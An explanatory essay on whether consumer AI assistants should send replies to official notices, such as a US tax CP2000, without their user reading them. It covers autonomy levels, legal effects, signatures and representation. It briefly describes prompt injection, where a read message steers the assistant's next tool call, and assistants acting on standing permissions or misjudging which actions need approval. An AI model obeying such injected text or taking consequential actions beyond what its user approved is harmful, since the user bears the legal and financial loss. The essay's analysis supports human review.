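# Should AI assistants be allowed to take consequential actions for their users without review?

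## What does it mean for an AI assistant to act without review?

An AI assistant is a software system that uses tools and connected accounts to act for one person, its user. It is built on a large language model, a program trained on an enormous body of text to produce new text in response to what it receives. The chatbots of the early 2020s used such models to answer questions, and users had to take any further action themselves. The assistants that OpenAI, Meta and Google offer to consumers in late 2026 can also search their user's mail, sign in to websites, fill in forms and send messages under the user's name.

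Most of the work people give AI assistants is small, and a mistake in it does little harm. Official notices are harder. These are letters or messages from an institution, such as a tax office, court, bank, or insurer, that start a deadline or change the recipient's rights or duties. Answering them is dull and people put it off, so it is an obvious task to give an assistant, but a wrong answer can be expensive. Whether an assistant should be free to send an answer before its user has read it depends partly on the law and on how often assistants make mistakes. It also depends on what "act" and "review" mean, and both are harder to define than they seem.

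### From an incoming letter to a sent reply

Maria, a hypothetical user, has given an assistant access to her email. The assistant finds a tax notice with a 30-day deadline.

The assistant goes through roughly five steps to get from that notice to a reply. First, it reads the message. Software around the model fetches the text and passes it to the model, which identifies the sender, the request and the deadline. Second, the assistant retrieves personal data relevant to the notice from Maria's mail, files and accounts. Third, it plans by writing a list of things to do. Fourth, it calls a tool. Fifth, it reports back to Maria.

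A language model can only produce text, so it can't send an email by itself. To send one, it writes a structured request, called a tool call, that names a tool and fills in what the tool needs, such as an address, a subject line, the body and perhaps an attachment. Ordinary software carries out the request and returns the result to the model as more text. The model then writes the next request or stops. It completes a whole errand by repeating this loop many times. If Maria is to check a reply before it is sent, she has to do so after the model writes the request and before the software carries it out.

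A tool call changes something outside the assistant when it sends, submits, pays, books or deletes something. Calls that read or retrieve only copy information to the assistant. An errand can involve many of these before anything outside changes. In TechRadar's *Google just made its AI agent free*, a reviewer asked Google's assistant to return a sweater. The assistant searched the reviewer's Gmail for the order, worked out whether the sweater still qualified for a refund, found the return policy on the retailer's website and prepared the form. Then it asked whether to submit. The reviewer held off, and at that point the retailer had no return request to process.

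The distinction between looking and acting is a little less clear than this example suggests. Google's *Use Gemini Spark to manage your tasks and workflows in Gemini Apps*, a help page for the assistant since renamed Tasks, warns that the assistant may share a user's name, contact details, files and preferences with the websites it visits. If an assistant types Maria's details into a site while "only" researching, it has already disclosed information about her. Reading also carries a risk, because a message can contain a prompt injection, which is text that the assistant wrongly treats as an instruction from its user. Reading the text changes nothing outside the assistant, but the assistant's next tool call may then be one the attacker chose.

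The tax office may see little of this, because a reply Maria has never seen can come from the same address as one she wrote. *Delegation Rights* (Zhang and Xu, 2026) points out that online services long assumed that the account holder was also the person operating the account. That assumption fails when an assistant operates the account, and the assistant doesn't need to break in, because it uses privileges its user already holds.

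### Which actions are consequential

A consequential action affects someone's money, rights, duties or reputation and is hard or impossible to undo. Four questions help to apply this definition. How large is the loss if the action is wrong? Can the user reverse it, and how much money or effort would that take? Does it have legal effect, such as making a contract or putting a formal statement on record? Does it affect people other than the user? The examples below apply these questions to five everyday actions.

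| Action | Size of loss | Reversibility | Legal effect | Other people | Consequential? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting mail into folders | Usually nil | Easy, if the user notices | None in itself | None | No, with one exception |
| Moving a meeting | Some wasted time | Easy until the day | Rarely any | The other guests | Rarely |
| Buying a phone charger | The price of the charger | Often possible through a return | A small purchase contract | Hardly any | Usually not |
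| Emailing a landlord to end a lease | Possibly a home | May need the landlord's agreement | Can end rights and duties | Anyone else who lives there | Yes |
| Signing a declaration to an institution | Can be large | A correction may be possible, but the first version may stay on file | Puts facts on record as true | Anyone the declaration names | Yes |

The four tests don't carry equal weight. Size, legal effect and effect on others measure what is at stake, while reversibility can keep a high-stakes action from being consequential. For example, an expensive hotel booking with free cancellation isn't consequential, at least until the cancellation period ends. A two-line email to a landlord costs nothing to send but may be very hard to take back.

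Reversibility also depends on the user finding out in time, which is why there is an exception for sorting mail. If the assistant files Maria's notice with the newsletters and she notices on day 3, she can move it back to her inbox before the deadline. By day 31 the deadline has passed, so moving it back won't help her much. A rule that covers only outgoing messages would miss this mistake, because the assistant hasn't sent or signed anything.

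Google and Meta distinguish consequential actions by the tool the assistant uses. Google's *Introducing Gemini Spark* gives spending money and sending emails as examples of high-stakes actions, and Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) gives sending an email or making a purchase as examples of sensitive ones. This approach is practical because software can detect that a request will send an email more easily than it can detect that the email ends a lease. However, it puts an invitation to dinner and a reply to a tax office in the same class, so the user gets the same sort of question about both.

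An assistant could instead try to sort actions by their effect, but *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) lists this among its open problems. A developer can instruct an assistant to seek approval before consequential actions, but the assistant may not reliably know which actions those are. The problem seems especially serious for official notices, because an assistant that misreads a notice as routine will probably also judge its reply to be routine, and so send a wrong reply without asking.

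### Degrees of review

Review here means that a person checks a specific action before it takes effect and can stop it. Users can be more or less involved than that. A user might write a reply herself, approve each action the assistant proposes, approve a plan, give a standing permission (consent in advance to a whole class of actions), or only read a report afterwards.

Feng and his co-authors, all at the University of Washington, offer the most convenient scale for this. They define autonomy as how far a developer designs an agent to operate without its user's involvement, and they name their five levels after the role left to the user: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for sorting AI agents by risk, adopts these levels and traces them back through the levels of driving automation to Sheridan and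 Verplank's older ten-level scale for remotely operating undersea equipment.

An operator stays in charge throughout. Maria writes her reply, and the assistant looks things up when she asks. This is the lowest level of autonomy on Feng and colleagues' scale, and it also includes agents that suggest actions but carry out none until the user approves.

A user acting as a collaborator shares the work with the agent, edits the plan directly and can take over at any moment. A user acting as a consultant has less control. The agent leads, and the user can comment on its plan, pause it or ask for changes, but may not be able to take over. Approving a plan falls roughly at this level, and it is easy to overestimate how much review that involves. If Maria agrees to "find the relevant records, prepare an answer, send it this week", she has reviewed the task but agreed to a reply that doesn't exist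 yet. She would have reviewed the reply only if the plan had included its finished text.

"Approver" is the second most autonomous level, though the name sounds strict. The agent contacts an approver only when it has failed at something, lacks a password, or has reached a consequential action that needs a signature. The user can say beforehand which actions require approval, and everything else in effect has standing permission. How much an approver reviews therefore depends on that list and on whether the agent recognises the items on it. Approving a whole class of actions can be almost as easy as approving one. The approval card in OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* may put "Allow low-risk actions" and "Always allow" right beside the button that approves the current action.

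An observer gets activity logs and an emergency off-switch. As an observer, Maria would learn from a report that her answer had gone to the tax office. She could complain or write again, but it would be too late to stop the first answer.

An assistant acts without review whenever a consequential action takes effect and the user's only involvement was approving a plan that didn't include it, granting a standing permission that covered it, or receiving a report afterward. This covers more than assistants acting with no approval at all, since the user agreed to something in the first two cases.

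Feng and colleagues also separate autonomy from what they call agency, which depends on the tools an agent can use. An assistant that constantly monitors an inbox but can't send email has a lot of autonomy and little agency. One that can reach all its user's accounts but asks before each step is the reverse. The distinction is useful in practice because a developer can adjust the two separately. Removing the "send" tool, for example, protects Maria even if the assistant misjudges when to ask.

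Not everyone separates autonomy from ability in this way. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of definitions and benchmarks, also covers a scale by Morris and colleagues on which autonomy rises as systems become more capable. Feng and colleagues argue that a developer can still require a very capable agent to consult its user at every turn. Current products support Feng and colleagues' view, since users can change how often an assistant consults them without changing the underlying model.

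The five levels fit less well when a whole agent is given one level, since the same assistant might archive newsletters with nobody watching and stop before every payment. For official notices, it makes more sense to ask about the level of each action. As a rough guide, Feng and colleagues suggest the operator level for high-stakes, high-expertise work in which a user's absence could have legal consequences, and the approver level for large numbers of lower-stakes decisions. This is a design argument with no experiment behind it, but a letter to a tax office looks much more like operator-level work.

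### What consumer assistants can do in December 2026

Early consumer agents already raised the issue. OpenAI's *Operator System Card*, from January 2025, lists hard-to-reverse mistakes among the risks of a system that used a web browser for its user, and describes confirmation prompts before critical actions. Feng and colleagues classed Operator as a collaborator-level agent. The main changes since then are that newer products keep working in the background, connect to far more of a person's life, and are available to many more people.

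OpenAI presented its version, called dots, on 29 September 2026. CBS News' *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent* reports that dots went first to the paid Pro and Business Premium plans. On 2 December OpenAI opened it to ChatGPT Plus subscribers worldwide, including in the European Economic Area, the United Kingdom and Switzerland. Plus costs $20 a month. Engadget's *OpenAI brings its Dots personal agents to users* reports that OpenAI had no date for offering dots to free accounts.

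A dot works on its own computer in the cloud. It can connect to email and calendars from Google, Microsoft or iCloud, to files in Google Drive, and to services from a directory of more than 10,000 plugins. It can fill in a saved login with the user's approval, and in the United States it can pay through a wallet if the user approves each purchase. When it has no task, it does research on its own initiative but can only read, according to The Indian Express' launch coverage, *OpenAI’s Dots explained*. As an example of a dot following its user's instructions, OpenAI describes one that drafts an email and waits for approval. The company also writes that dots now ask less often for permission they already have but still check before "important actions", which the announcement doesn't define.

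Meta released Muse in the United States in September 2026, free for most uses. It too runs on a dedicated cloud computer, opens a browser, fills in forms, negotiates for the user and keeps working after the user closes the app. Fox Business' *Meta introduces Muse, a personal AI agent that can send emails* lists connections to email, calendars, payments, health, shopping and smart-home devices. It also reports that Muse can send emails autonomously, but this is only loosely true if, as Meta says, users choose whether Muse may send emails or only read them, and Muse checks with them before sending. Engadget's *Meta reveals its AI agent that can shop* reports that some "low-risk" tasks go ahead without sign-off and quotes Meta's admission that Muse will still make mistakes.

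Google's Tasks has the widest free release of the three. Woodward's *Put Gemini to work for you* (2026) announced on 17 November that it was free in six countries. Google extended this to 190 countries and territories on 2 December, though La Nación's *Gemini Tasks, el agente de IA de Google, ya está disponible* (2026) reports that the European Economic Area, the United Kingdom, Switzerland and Nigeria are still excluded. Tasks connects to Gmail, Calendar, Drive, Docs and Maps, and, by Google's count, to more than 50 outside apps. In Gmail it can search, draft, forward and reply. According to Google's *Gemini Spark now integrates with Chrome*, the Chrome integration adds access to the user's logged-in accounts and saved passwords, with permission, at first only in the United States.

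Tasks can also run on a schedule or when an event triggers them. Google designed the assistant to ask before it sends communications, makes purchases or submits web forms. But on its help page, the company tells users to avoid scheduling anything sensitive, because they may not be able to stop an unintended action if a task runs while they are offline.

The Fox Business report describes Muse as modelled on OpenClaw, an open-source agent. The Indian Express names Instinct, SpaceXAI's Grok Bot and Microsoft's Autopilot as further competitors, some for work and some for private errands.

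The providers mostly advertise refunds, bookings, shopping and cheaper bills. But an assistant that can return a sweater already has much the same functions (search the mail, open the website, prepare the form, submit) that it would need to reply to a tax office, at least where the office accepts email or has an online form. Maria's assistant could probably finish a draft on the day it found the notice. Whether she reads that draft before it goes to the tax office depends on what she has connected, what she has permitted, and whether the assistant recognises that it should ask her about the letter.

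## What can a reply to an official notice commit a person to?

A reply to an official notice can change its sender's legal position even if it reads like ordinary correspondence. Someone who mentions a share sale in a letter to a tax office, for example, admits that the sale happened. A person can also admit something by leaving it out. Under the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, which govern civil cases in US federal courts, a defendant who answers a complaint admits most of the allegations she doesn't deny.

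A reply that admits a debt can also give the creditor more time to sue. In England and Wales, a signed written acknowledgement of an ordinary debt restarts the six-year period for suing, unless that period has already run out. An email asking to pay in March could have this effect if it admits the debt and carries the debtor's signature.

A person replying to a notice can also give up a right of appeal, or disclose more than the institution needs. If Maria sends a full year's brokerage statement to prove what she paid for one holding, the tax office learns about every other sale on it. Some replies include a formal declaration, and knowingly making a false one can be a crime.

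Not replying has legal effects too. A defendant in a US federal civil case normally has 21 days to answer after receiving the complaint. In England and Wales the usual period is 14 days from service of the details of the claim, or 28 if the defendant first acknowledges it. If the defendant misses the deadline, the claimant can ask for a default judgment, which is a win granted because the other side didn't respond. Courts can set the judgment aside, but the defendant has to apply and give a good reason, such as a real prospect of defending the claim.

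### Maria's notice

Maria's notice is a CP2000. The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) sends one when a tax return doesn't match what employers, banks or brokers reported. According to the IRS's *Topic no. 652, Notice of underreported income*, an automated system finds the mismatch and an examiner looks at the return before the notice goes out. The notice is a proposal, so receiving it doesn't by itself mean that Maria owes more.

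Maria's broker reported that she sold shares for $20,000, and she left the sale off her return. She had paid $18,500 for the shares, so her gain was $1,500. At a tax rate of 15%, she owes $225. The IRS has the sale price but not the purchase price, so it treats the whole $20,000 as gain and proposes $3,000 in additional tax. Maria did make a mistake, but the proposed tax is more than 13 times what she owes.

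Brotman's *CP2000 Notice*, a tax lawyer's guide, describes the notices as frequently wrong about share sales for this reason. TaxAudit's *I Received a CP2000 Notice from the IRS Regarding Securities I Sold* adds that brokers have had to report the purchase price of most shares bought after 2010, so Maria's are presumably older. It also says that the IRS assumes a short-term gain when it has no purchase date. Short-term gains are taxed at ordinary income rates, so the IRS would actually propose $4,400 for someone in the 22% bracket. The example uses one rate for simplicity and leaves out interest and penalties.

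Maria has 30 days from the date on the notice to respond, or 60 if she lives outside the United States. The IRS accepts replies by upload, fax and post but doesn't list email, so an assistant that only answers the email in which it found the notice won't have replied to the IRS. The assistant would also need to check that the notice is genuine, since the IRS warns of tax scams by email, phone and post.

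### Five possible replies

The table sets out what Maria could do and what each choice would mean for her.

| Reply | Deadline | Legal effect | Can she undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for more time | Before day 30 | Settles nothing about the tax; interest continues on whatever she owes | Yes |
| Send purchase records | Day 30, or a later date the IRS allows | Admits the sale and disputes the size of the gain; keeps access to the Tax Court | She can add or correct evidence, but can't take back what she disclosed |
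| Dispute the whole change | The same | Keeps access to the Tax Court; without evidence, probably leads to a notice of deficiency | Mostly, though any false statement stays on file |
| Agree | The same | Consents to the $3,000 and gives up a Tax Court challenge to these changes | Mainly by paying and claiming a refund |
| Ignore it | None | Leads to a notice of deficiency, with 90 days to petition the Tax Court | Yes, until the 90 days end |

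Asking for more time is the safest of these replies. Maria can call the number on the notice or send a written request, but she shouldn't assume the IRS has agreed just because her assistant has asked.

The accurate reply is to send the purchase records. The response form has only two main choices, agreeing with all the changes or disagreeing with "some or all" of them, so Maria has to tick the disagreement box even though she accepts that she left out the sale. She encloses a signed statement and copies of her records. TaxAudit also recommends enclosing the tax forms that report the sale and calculate the gain. If the evidence settles part of the mismatch, the IRS sends a revised CP2000. In Maria's case the new calculation should come to $225, and she can safely agree to it.

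A general dispute uses the same box but differs in what Maria writes and encloses. If her assistant writes that she owes nothing, or that the sale wasn't hers, it replaces a correct partial objection with a false complete one. After a reply disputing the notice, the IRS may accept the original return, ask for more information or issue a notice of deficiency, according to *Notice CP 2000*, a guide from the Taxpayer Advocate Service, an independent organisation within the IRS.

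Maria would regret agreeing more than any other reply, although it looks the most cooperative. Under the terms beside the agreement box on the sample form in the IRS's *Notice CP2000* (2018), the signer consents to the tax and can't challenge the changes in the Tax Court unless the IRS later decides she owes still more for that year. She can still claim a refund, so Maria could pay $3,000 and try to get $2,775 back, but she would have to start a new claim to recover money she never owed. The usual time limit for that claim is three years from filing the return or two years from paying the tax, whichever is later.

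People have also been able to agree that they owed a tax without ticking the agreement box, by sending a request that seemed to be only about payment. The IRS's *IMF Automated Underreporter (AUR) Control*, a 2008 staff manual, told clerks how to sort replies that arrived after a notice of deficiency. A signed request to pay in instalments, with no comments on it, counted as agreement to the tax. A tick in a disagreement box or any written comment made the reply a disagreement, and full payment without a signature didn't count as consent. These instructions are old, and the IRS now tells people who agree and apply for a payment plan to return the signed response form as well.

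### What happens if Maria does nothing

Ignoring the CP2000 is less final than agreeing to it. If the IRS hears nothing by the response date, it sends a statutory notice of deficiency (CP3219A), which lets a taxpayer take the dispute to the US Tax Court before paying. By missing day 30, Maria loses the easier way to correct the figure, but she can still contest it.

The second deadline is much stricter. The Taxpayer Advocate Service's *Notice CP3219A* gives taxpayers 90 days from the date of the notice to file a petition with the court, or 150 if the IRS addressed the notice to someone outside the United States. The IRS can't extend the period. Maria may still settle the matter by sending her purchase records to the IRS, but the 90 days continue while she waits for an answer. An assistant could write a good letter to the IRS on day 80, mark the job as done, and let her lose her chance to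 go to court.

The notice may also be hard for an assistant to find. The IRS has to send it by certified or registered mail to the taxpayer's last known address, so an assistant that watches only an inbox could miss it. The mail can be late too. On 20 December 2023, the IRS mailed a notice to Nate and Jaya Maniktala, a couple who contested their tax for 2018 and 2019. The last day to file was 19 March 2024, but they didn't receive the notice until 9 July. They filed ten days later.

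The Tax Court dismissed the Maniktalas' petition as late, but the Eighth Circuit, a federal appeals court, reversed that decision in August 2026. In *Maniktala v. Commissioner of Internal Revenue*, Judge Kelly (2026) found that Congress hadn't clearly made the deadline "jurisdictional", which would mean that the court has no power to hear a case filed after it. The Tax Court may therefore extend the deadline for reasons of fairness, which is called equitable tolling. The Eighth Circuit sent the case back for the Tax Court to decide whether the Maniktalas qualified.

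Whether Maria could get the same treatment depends on where she lives. Kelly lists the Second, Third and Sixth Circuits as agreeing and the Seventh and Ninth as ruling the other way. The Fourth Circuit joined the more flexible side in November, according to Glover's *4th Circ. Says Tax Court Filing Deadline Isn't Jurisdictional* (2026). Liskow's *Fourth Circuit Rules Tax Court May Hear Late-Filed Tax Petitions* (2026) reports that the taxpayer in that case had wrongly thought he had 150 days, and stresses that only extraordinary circumstances may excuse a late filing. The First Circuit took a middle position in a case about a company's liability for unpaid taxes. It held that the deadline wasn't jurisdictional but that courts couldn't extend it for fairness, as Kostro's *Tax Court's Petition Deadline Isn't Flexible, 1st Circ. Rules* (2026) explains.

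Even where tolling is available, a court may refuse it. The Tax Adviser's *garden variety mistake does not give rise to equitable tolling* covers an employment-tax case in which the Tax Court accepted that it could excuse a late petition but declined to. A miscounted deadline might well look like the same kind of ordinary mistake, whether Maria or her assistant made it.

Filing late may also be worse than not filing. In the Maniktala case, the government argued that if the deadline isn't jurisdictional, dismissing a late petition fixes the tax at the IRS's figure and blocks any later refund claim. Kelly didn't decide whether the government was right about this, only that the argument wasn't enough to make the deadline jurisdictional. If the government is right, an assistant that files a hopeless late petition just in case could take away Maria's only remaining remedy.

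If Maria ignores both notices and files nothing, she ends up roughly where she would have been if she had agreed at the start, but with more interest and perhaps penalties. She gets a bill for $3,000, which she can pay and then claim a refund. The time limit for refund claims is stricter, because the Supreme Court held in an earlier case, which Kelly cites, that equitable tolling doesn't apply to it.

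### Notices with less room for error

If Maria does not answer the CP2000, she gets another notice and so a second chance. Many British and European notices offer less protection, and paying promptly sometimes ends the dispute.

In England, for example, a motorist who gets a council parking penalty can usually pay half the charge within 14 days, but payment closes the case and normally ends the right to challenge it. Someone with a good defence therefore has to object instead of paying. If the council rejects an early objection, or the motorist doesn't pay, the vehicle's owner gets a formal notice and has 28 days to make representations. If the council rejects those too, the owner has another 28 days to appeal to an independent tribunal. The council can increase the charge by half, and then register it as a debt with a court, if the owner misses these deadlines.

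If paying a notice ends the right to dispute it, an assistant that has learned to pay small bills early for the discount would handle it badly. The charge might be only £35, and paying it might look routine. Someone who pays a disputed tax to the IRS, by contrast, can normally still claim the money back. An assistant can therefore infer little from the amount of a payment about what the user gives up by making it.

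The main danger with benefit decisions is missing a deadline. For most UK benefits, a claimant who disagrees with the Department for Work and Pensions has one month from the date of the decision to ask for a "mandatory reconsideration", in which the department looks at the decision again. She usually needs to do this before appealing to a tribunal. The department can accept a late request if there is a good reason, generally up to 13 months after the decision.

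Germany also gives people one month to object to most social-benefit decisions, but the objection must be in writing, in an approved secure electronic form, or recorded in person at the office. An ordinary email doesn't count. If Maria lived in Germany, her assistant could email a well-argued objection on day 2 and still miss the deadline. The decision would then become binding, though she could later ask the authority to reopen it if it was unlawful, with limits on back payments.

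### What a signature asserts

Maria has to sign the form whether she agrees or disagrees, but if she signs to agree, she also asserts that she understands the consequences. The IRS's 2018 sample has the words "I consent to the assessment of my 2017 income tax, and understand that" beside the agreement box, followed by those consequences. One is that she gives up her right to go to Tax Court. If her assistant signs and she has never seen the form, the assertion is false even if the tax figure is correct. Both spouses must sign to agree if they filed a joint return, so one spouse's assistant signing for both would be speaking for someone who isn't its user.

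The sample response form doesn't include a declaration under penalty of perjury, which would expose the signer to prosecution if she knowingly lied. But a federal law, section 1001 of Title 18 of the US Code, makes it a crime to knowingly and wilfully make a materially false statement to a federal agency, even without an oath. If Maria also has other income or deductions to report, she needs to file an amended return, Form 1040-X, which does include a perjury declaration.

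On a US tax return, the signer declares that she has examined the return and that it is true, correct and complete to the best of her knowledge and belief. She is making claims about what she did and what she believes, as well as about her taxes. She doesn't promise that every number is right. An honest mistake isn't perjury, and the tax offence in section 7206 of the Internal Revenue Code requires that the signer wilfully declare something she doesn't believe.

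Software can sign Maria's name to a declaration that she examined the return, but the declaration is true only if she did. The IRS already separates entering the signature from examining the return when an accountant files electronically. On Form 8879, the taxpayer declares that she has examined a copy of the return and authorises the accountant's firm to enter a PIN as her signature. An assistant could enter Maria's signature in the same way if she had the finished document in front of her first. A standing permission to "sign tax forms" wouldn't meet that condition.

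Courts have similar rules. Under the Tax Court's Rule 33, a person who signs a petition certifies that she has read it and believes, after reasonable inquiry, that it has a proper basis. In England and Wales, many court documents need a "statement of truth". A person can face proceedings for contempt of court for making a false one, or causing someone else to make one, without honestly believing it.

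People often sign things they haven't read, and many taxpayers barely look at what their accountant prepared. But a paid preparer also signs the return, based on what the preparer knows, and can face penalties. An assistant provides no second signer, so if Maria hasn't read the declaration either, no person has vouched for the facts in it. Prosecutors might then find it hard to prove that she knowingly lied, unless she deliberately avoided finding out. That wouldn't settle whether the mistake excuses her from the consequences of the reply.

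### Who may represent Maria

Institutions do let other people deal with them on someone's behalf, but they have rules about who those people can be.

The most limited version is on the CP2000 response form, where Maria can name someone to discuss the notice with the IRS and provide information. The form has spaces for that person's full name, address, phone numbers and the best time to call. The IRS states that this contact may not sign returns, enter into agreements or otherwise represent her. Even if the IRS accepted an assistant's name in that box, which seems very unlikely, the assistant couldn't agree to the $3,000 or the corrected $225.

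For wider authority, Maria needs Form 2848, a power of attorney for tax matters. She must list the type of tax and the years covered, and sign the form. Her representative must be an individual eligible to practise before the IRS, such as a lawyer, a certified public accountant or an enrolled agent (a tax specialist licensed by the IRS). Close relatives can also qualify. The representative must declare, under penalty of perjury, which category they fall under and that the IRS hasn't suspended or disbarred them. Even then, a representative can sign a tax return for Maria only in limited situations, such as illness or a long absence from the country.

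An assistant doesn't meet these conditions because it isn't an individual, holds no licence and can't make a declaration it could be punished for breaking. The company that provides it could be named on Form 8821, which would let the company receive a taxpayer's confidential information but not argue or agree to anything on her behalf.

HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), the UK tax authority, also uses the word "agent" for a person or firm that a taxpayer has authorised. A professional agent registers with HMRC and gets the client's authorisation for particular taxes. HMRC expects agents to sign in with their own credentials, whereas an AI assistant usually works inside its user's account with the user's login. HMRC also lets people appoint a friend or relative as a "trusted helper", but that role is also meant for a person.

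A general power of attorney doesn't solve the problem either. In England and Wales, the Mental Capacity Act 2005 requires the holder of a lasting power of attorney to be an adult or, for property and financial affairs only, a trust corporation. Many US states have adopted a model law that requires the holder to be a "person", a term that includes companies but not software. A company willing to take on the role would owe the duties of a legal agent, a much larger commitment than supplying an app.

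## Who gains and who bears the cost when assistants handle official business?

Maria could hire an accountant to deal with the IRS, but the fee might well be more than the $225 she owes. Many people in her position answer official notices without help, or don't answer them at all. An assistant is free or costs $20 a month, and it can do most of the work that puts people off. The institutions that have to read the responses may not welcome them.

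Researchers in public administration call the learning, paperwork and stress of dealing with an institution "administrative burden". Moynihan, Herd and Harvey (2015) divided it into learning, compliance and psychological costs. Schmitz, Hammond and Chan (2026) use the same division in *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* to work out where AI could help.

### How an assistant lowers the burden

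Learning costs are the effort of finding out what a letter means, which rules apply and what a person could claim. The UK government's website has more than 80,000 pages of guidance, and some government call centres take around 100,000 calls a day, according to *Millions to get faster, easier access to government support*, an announcement from the UK's technology department. An assistant can compare the guidance with the user's records. It could tell Maria that the $3,000 is only a proposal and explain why it is too high. If it runs on a schedule, it could also look for benefits she has never heard of.

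Compliance costs are the practical work. Maria has to find an old brokerage statement, fill in the forms used to calculate her gain, write an explanation and get it all to the IRS by day 30. An assistant with access to her files could do nearly everything before she signs.

Psychological burdens include stress, stigma and the frustration of explaining the same problem to a different official each time. An assistant can remember the history of a case, check its progress and contact the user only when she needs to do something. It could also deal with rejections and follow-up calls.

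The assistant can do most of this without sending anything Maria hasn't read. It can explain a notice without sending a message. If it prepares the whole reply, Maria still has to read, correct and sign it, which might take her fifteen minutes instead of an evening. Letting it send the reply unread would save her those fifteen minutes.

People who avoid letters from a tax office or a creditor because they dread them stand to gain more than others from an assistant that sends replies without review. To check a reply properly, they would have to read the letter, which is part of the task they were avoiding.

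More time could also help a user who can't be reached. Suppose Maria goes into hospital on day 5 and comes home on day 40. Her assistant has a good draft and nobody to approve it. Sending the draft would meet the deadline, but asking the IRS for more time would be a much smaller step and would also protect her, if the IRS agreed. She could give the assistant standing permission to make such requests without letting it make any claims about her shares.

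This solution fails for some of the strictest deadlines, such as the one for a Tax Court petition, and Maria would have to read the petition before signing it anyway. UK benefit rules are more flexible, and a month in hospital would probably justify a late request. The best case for sending a full reply unread therefore covers only users who can't be reached, whose deadline nobody can extend, and who have no relative or adviser with authority to act.

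### What people lose by not answering

People often fail to answer lawsuits, at least in American debt cases. *How Debt Collectors Are Transforming the Business of State Courts*, a 2020 review of the available court data by the Pew Charitable Trusts, found that courts resolved more than 70% of debt collection suits by default judgment in the places that had data for the previous decade. Fewer than 10% of defendants had a lawyer, while nearly all the companies suing them did. The review also estimated that these suits rose from fewer than 1.7 million in 1993 to about 4 million in 2013, or from one in nine civil cases to one in four.

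An assistant wouldn't have turned all those defaults into wins. Some defendants owed the full amount and had no defence. Others never received the papers, which in the United States usually arrive by hand or post, so an assistant watching an inbox wouldn't have seen them either. The 70% measures how often people don't respond, so the share who lost money they could have kept must be smaller. Sending a court answer without review is also risky, since an omission can count as an admission.

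There are signs that AI is getting more people to act in court. Schmitz and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Shah and Levy that found a "dramatic increase" since 2022 in both the share of US federal court cases in which people represent themselves and the average length of those cases. But creditors bring most consumer debt suits in state courts, so the study doesn't show whether fewer of those suits now end in default.

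A field experiment with the IRS offers better evidence on why people fail to act. In *Psychological Frictions and the Incomplete Take-Up of Social Benefits* (2015), the economists Saurabh Bhargava and Dayanand Manoli studied 35,050 tax filers in California. All of them appeared to qualify for the Earned Income Tax Credit, a payment to people on low earnings, but hadn't claimed it despite a first reminder. The group had left $26 million unclaimed, or about $740 each.

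Bhargava and Manoli sent these people a second mailing and randomly varied its design. To claim the money, a recipient had to complete, sign and return a short worksheet. About 14% responded to a notice as complicated as the original. A simpler layout raised the response rate to about 23%, and a simple notice that also showed the size of the possible payment raised it to about 31%. Messages meant to reduce stigma, fear of an audit or the perceived effort of applying didn't produce a similar increase.

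The best notice led to about 170 more claims per 1,000 people than the complicated one. A drafting assistant could do what worked here by reminding people, simplifying the request and showing them the money they could claim. The people who claimed still signed and returned the worksheet themselves.

Even so, about 69% of those who got the best notice didn't respond. Filing claims for them might have reached some of them, but the experiment didn't test that. Some may have moved house, and others may not have qualified after all, in which case a claim filed without their knowledge could have got them into trouble. The experiment also predates AI assistants by years, and people may take a letter from the IRS more seriously than a notification from an app.

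### Who gains most and who is left out

People with valuable rights and no professional help probably have the most to gain. The director of a large company already has an accountant to answer a CP2000 tax notice, while someone who works nights, reads English with difficulty or is too ill to deal with paperwork may have nobody. Tennison chairs a panel that advises the UK's Government Digital Service (GDS). In *Update from the GDS Responsible AI Advisory Panel* (2026), she sees potential for AI to make public services more accessible to people who speak English as a second language or need support outside working hours. She also warns that inaccurate advice can harm the people who follow it. Someone who used an assistant because she couldn't read an official letter is badly placed to spot a mistake in the reply.

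Many of these people may never use an assistant. Hargrove (2026), in *Answers in seconds, 24/7*, cites figures from Ofcom, the UK communications regulator, in which 54% of adults said they used AI tools, up from 31% a year earlier. That still leaves out nearly half of adults, and using a chatbot is a much smaller step than connecting an assistant to email and a tax account. Google's free assistant isn't available in the UK, and people have to pay for OpenAI's. People who get notices on paper also have to photograph or scan them before an assistant can help.

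The simplified IRS notice avoided this problem because everyone in that arm of the experiment received it without having to install anything or grant access to their email.

Assistants could even leave people who don't use them worse off. If their neighbours use assistants to file more appeals, non-users wait longer in the same queue. Businesses that regularly pursue claims can use AI too. A debt collector that can prepare suits more cheaply may bring more of them, and the people it sues would then need help just to respond.

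In Computer Weekly's *Flood warning*, Tom Loosemore, a partner at the consultancy Public Digital, describes how cheap a tax appeal might become. He asked an assistant built on OpenClaw whether his home's council tax band, which determines his local property tax, was fair compared with his neighbours'. It told him that his band was higher than all of theirs and suggested next steps. Loosemore stopped it there, but he believes it would have gathered floor areas and old sale prices, written a better appeal than he could, and submitted it, all for about 12p.

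The last part is his prediction. Besides the work of reading the appeal, which would have fallen to the Valuation Office Agency, there was another reason to stop. A challenge to a council tax band can raise the band as well as lower it, and it can change the neighbours' bands too. An assistant that finds a difference between two houses' bands may not have enough information to determine which band is wrong.

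### The UK's trial of a public assistant

The UK government has been exploring whether to provide an assistant itself. Its August 2025 press release, *AI helpers could coach people into careers and help them move home*, described AI agents that could fill in forms, complete applications and book appointments. The first trial would cover jobs and skills. If it went well, later versions might help people who had moved house update their driving licence, register with a doctor and join the right electoral roll. The government planned to spend six to twelve months on a prototype with an AI company, keep ownership of the product, and make its use optional. A national rollout could begin in late 2027.

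In January 2026 the government chose Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, to help build and pilot the assistant. It would give job seekers career advice, explain what support was available, direct them to the right services and remember earlier conversations. Users would control what it remembered and could opt out. Anthropic called the system "agentic", but none of these initial tasks requires it to send an application that the user hasn't read. DSIT's *Top British AI expertise to help spark renewal of public services* said the pilot would probably begin later that year.

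The GDS pilot had started by 16 March 2026, when a minister said in a written answer to Parliament that it was running and would be "concluding soon" (Murray, 2026, *Government Departments*). Asked about user satisfaction, call volumes and accuracy, Murray gave no results but said the final reporting would consider accuracy and value. As of December 2026, the government doesn't appear to have published that evaluation or confirmed the 2027 rollout.

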